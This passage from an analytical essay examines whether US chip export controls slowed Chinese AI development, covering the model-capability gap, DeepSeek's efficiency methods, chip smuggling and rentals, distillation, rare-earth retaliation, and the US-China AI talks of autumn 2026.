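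Stanford's percentage is hard to interpret. The scores are near 1,500 and work like chess ratings, so a 2.7% difference is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model in roughly 56% of comparisons. Most people ask ordinary questions, which both models answer well. The same measure showed a gap of 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025, so by this standard China had nearly caught up before falling slightly further behind.

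Epoch also found in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. The figure covers models from every country, and Meta's were the best open-weight models for part of the period, so it measures how quickly capabilities spread rather than China's position.

For a contest over power, CAISI's eight-month estimate is probably the best of these figures, because programming and hacking matter more than pleasant conversation. CAISI may be biased, since it belongs to the same department that writes the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. All the estimates compare released models, so none of them measures how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

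The gap between American and Chinese models has neither widened nor closed decisively since 2022. If a two-year advantage in computing power produces a lead of about eight months in models, expanding computing power achieves less than its advocates hope. This is partly because rival American companies divide the computing power among themselves and use much of it to serve customers, while a Chinese laboratory only has to keep up with one of them. Chinese developers' response to their shortage of computing power explains the rest.

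### Doing more with less

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and programming. It had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, weakened chips sold before the October 2023 rules. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit. This is a very clear case of the controls causing an innovation, because only buyers of the weakened chip had the problem. Other savings are harder to credit to the controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. This method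 saves money for everyone, and Western laboratories had developed it earlier. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips.

Other observers see the same mixture of causes. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, writes that export restrictions pushed Chinese firms towards innovations of their own. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was more focused on efficiency, wide adoption and robots than on AGI, partly because it lacked computing power and partly because the government wanted those things anyway. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven CAISI tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In CAISI's earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's models had cost more than American ones and performed worse.

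Cheap, open models may also help China in areas the controls barely affect. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that as models need less computing power to run, Chinese factories can use them to produce industrial data that nobody else has. If so, the United States could lead in training models and still face a strong competitor in manufacturing.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and copied answers

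Efficiency explains only part of how China kept up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Mint describes an American prosecution in which an export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's servers. The company showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real machines, which prosecutors say had gone to China.

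The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes about 22% of China's AI computing power in 2026 to smuggled chips and 24% to chips rented abroad. Without either source, and with nothing to replace them, China would have had little more than half as much. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has not allowed into China, but they can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them legally in Malaysia.

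Chinese developers have also trained models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Pearson (2026) reported in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* that a committee of the House of Representatives called the practice "industrial-scale fraud". The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and favours strict controls. Distillation is the cheap method that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected followers to use, and a ban on chip sales doesn't prevent it.

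The November 2026 rule may cut China off from much of the computing power it rents, which could free that power for American companies. One Singapore cloud company, whose main customer has been the Chinese company ByteDance, now wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its customers by the middle of 2027. But people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller operators might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

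That would leave a leader that worries about unseen rivals worse off. American officials can at least find out who is renting a data centre in Malaysia, and under the old arrangement they could have asked its owner to report large training runs. They would know much less about the same chips in an unmarked building in China. The Osirak raid may likewise have made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to observe. The Commerce Department is hiring more export officers, with 20 expected worldwide by the end of 2026, up from eight a year earlier, but that still seems very few for the size of the trade.

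### The case that the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed its next model. When the rental rule appeared, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, describing the combined restrictions as a "total lockdown" in the short term. These people have an interest in getting the rules relaxed, but companies also paid smugglers and rented chips thousands of kilometres away, which they would have had little reason to do if domestic chips were good enough.

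China has not replaced the missing chips either. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, from 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States put under export controls in December 2024. Epoch thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026.

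Denial has so far worked better than it did with uranium, since China has not produced a rival to Nvidia after four years of effort and heavy spending. But American analysts also trusted the uranium embargo. The forecasts of Huawei's output depend on assumptions about memory, equipment and smuggling that outsiders can't easily check, and the Institute for Progress and Feith both support the controls.

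On this evidence, the controls probably kept Chinese developers from catching up, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The delay seems to have been months rather than years. If the eight-month gap would otherwise have closed, the controls preserved a lead of the size that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. They didn't produce a lead large enough to make China give up.

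### What China had already planned

China's drive to make its own chips is older than the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, made self-sufficiency an industrial goal in 2015 and issued a national AI plan in 2017. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a more recent state fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and other technologies, but that fund continues a policy that was nearly a decade old. The United States had also put pressure on China before the controls, restricting Huawei's supplies in 2019 and 2020.

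The export controls made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them, so Huawei had few demanding customers. Now both companies tell investors that Chinese laboratories will have to rely more on domestic chips. Each sale Huawei makes as a result pays for its next design and gives its engineers a chance to fix its software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as buggy and badly documented.

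The H200 decision was a partial test of whether the United States could reverse China's move away from American chips, and the answer was mostly no. When Washington allowed the chips to be sold to China, Beijing restricted their import to protect Chinese producers, and about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. A government that only wanted the strongest AI as soon as possible would have let them in. The controls may have convinced Chinese leaders never to depend on American chips again, or those leaders may have wanted independence since 2014 and now been able to insist on it. Both are probably true to some extent. Either way, a leading country that lifts its export controls may not regain the customers it lost.

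Econometric studies can separate the effects of export controls from existing trends more formally, but they have mostly examined the sellers. Economists led by Matteo Crosignani at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls with similar suppliers whose customers did not. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value in total, and afterwards borrowed less, earned less and employed fewer people. They also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The study mostly concerns controls on named Chinese firms, many of them imposed before 2022, so it is better evidence of how controls hurt the leader than of how they affect a rival's AI.

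A similar comparison for Chinese AI companies would be difficult because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip controls. Demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, and Chinese companies would have spent more on AI in 2023 even without the controls. A rise in Chinese investment after October 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the controls provoked it.

### Rare earths

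China's use of rare earths is better evidence of provocation, because the dates are close together and the Chinese government had a specific demand. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply. China restricted several of them in April 2025, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that restarting the shipments required the United States to let Nvidia resume sales.

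The second round was closer to a pure security dilemma. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met that autumn, both sides backed down, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the new ownership rule until 9 November 2026.

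China's control of rare earths gives it some of the power over a leader's supplies that the follower needed in Sytsma's simulations. Its threat twice made the United States relax the policy meant to protect the American lead, though it did not end that lead. China also has much to lose from a breakdown in trade, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to interruptions in the supply of chips. That may be why each round ended in a truce.

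### Companies that feared a leader

Fear of Google, then the leading AI company, helped create OpenAI, which later took the lead. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and employed a large share of the field's best researchers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email is better evidence than a public statement because Altman was writing only to Musk, but he wanted Musk's support, and Musk was already known to fear Google.

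The same fear then divided OpenAI. In 2017 two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was asking for could give him one. Musk left the board in 2018. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees, who disagreed with the company's direction and wanted more emphasis on safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Building this lead therefore alarmed outsiders, but it also trained OpenAI's future competitors, gave them a reason to leave and persuaded investors that the technology worked.

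Ordinary profit would have attracted some competitors anyway. Google was not trying to deter anybody in 2015, so this case tests how people react to dominance rather than to a deliberate build-up. The rising cost of frontier models also drove some companies out. In 2024 three well-funded start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, largely gave up competing at the frontier, and many of their leading staff went to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI leaves out these exits, which are a kind of entry deterrence.

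Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Yet this concentration didn't give them control over who has the best model, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic and own stakes in them. A company with spare capacity often earns more by renting it to a competitor than by keeping it idle as a deterrent.

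Leads in AI models have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the best-known public ranking for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had each held first place, often for only weeks or a few months. New methods have also spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later.

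Keeping a capability away from the public has not delayed competitors much either. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it solved about 71% of the institute's hardest cyber tasks, compared with 69% for Mythos, well within the margin of error. The two companies must have been working on similar models at the same time, so OpenAI did not need to copy Anthropic. A company that thinks it is alone at the frontier may not know what its competitor will release next month.

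This record is a reason for caution about premise 3. It is weaker evidence about governments, because American companies can hire one another's staff, raise money from the same investors and buy the same chips, while a Chinese laboratory can do much less of this. The gap between the two countries has been steadier than the gaps between American companies, which suggests that limits on access to staff, money and chips protect a lead for a while.

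### Talks in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 prominent people in technology and politics, including Amodei in his essay on pacing the frontier, called for restraint. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. The subject of the dialogue is "super intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese text. Trump uses "super intelligence" as his name for AI in general, so the American wording does not show that either government was discussing machines far beyond human ability.

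Before the next meeting, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rental rule took effect. Bessent, whose department had helped to write that rule, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement Bessent described goes somewhat further than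 the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these commitments slows development. Testing methods can help both sides without revealing either's progress, so exchanging them would do little to shorten the delay in detection that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An incident channel could help with the misjudgments Kreps worries about by stopping a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

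The talks count against the strongest version of the argument that denying China chips makes cooperation impossible. Chinese officials had warned Washington against new chip restrictions the week before, but Xi still met Trump. It is impossible to tell whether China would have offered more without the restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved, that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Data centres that already rent large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies have until February to get a licence or drop those customers.
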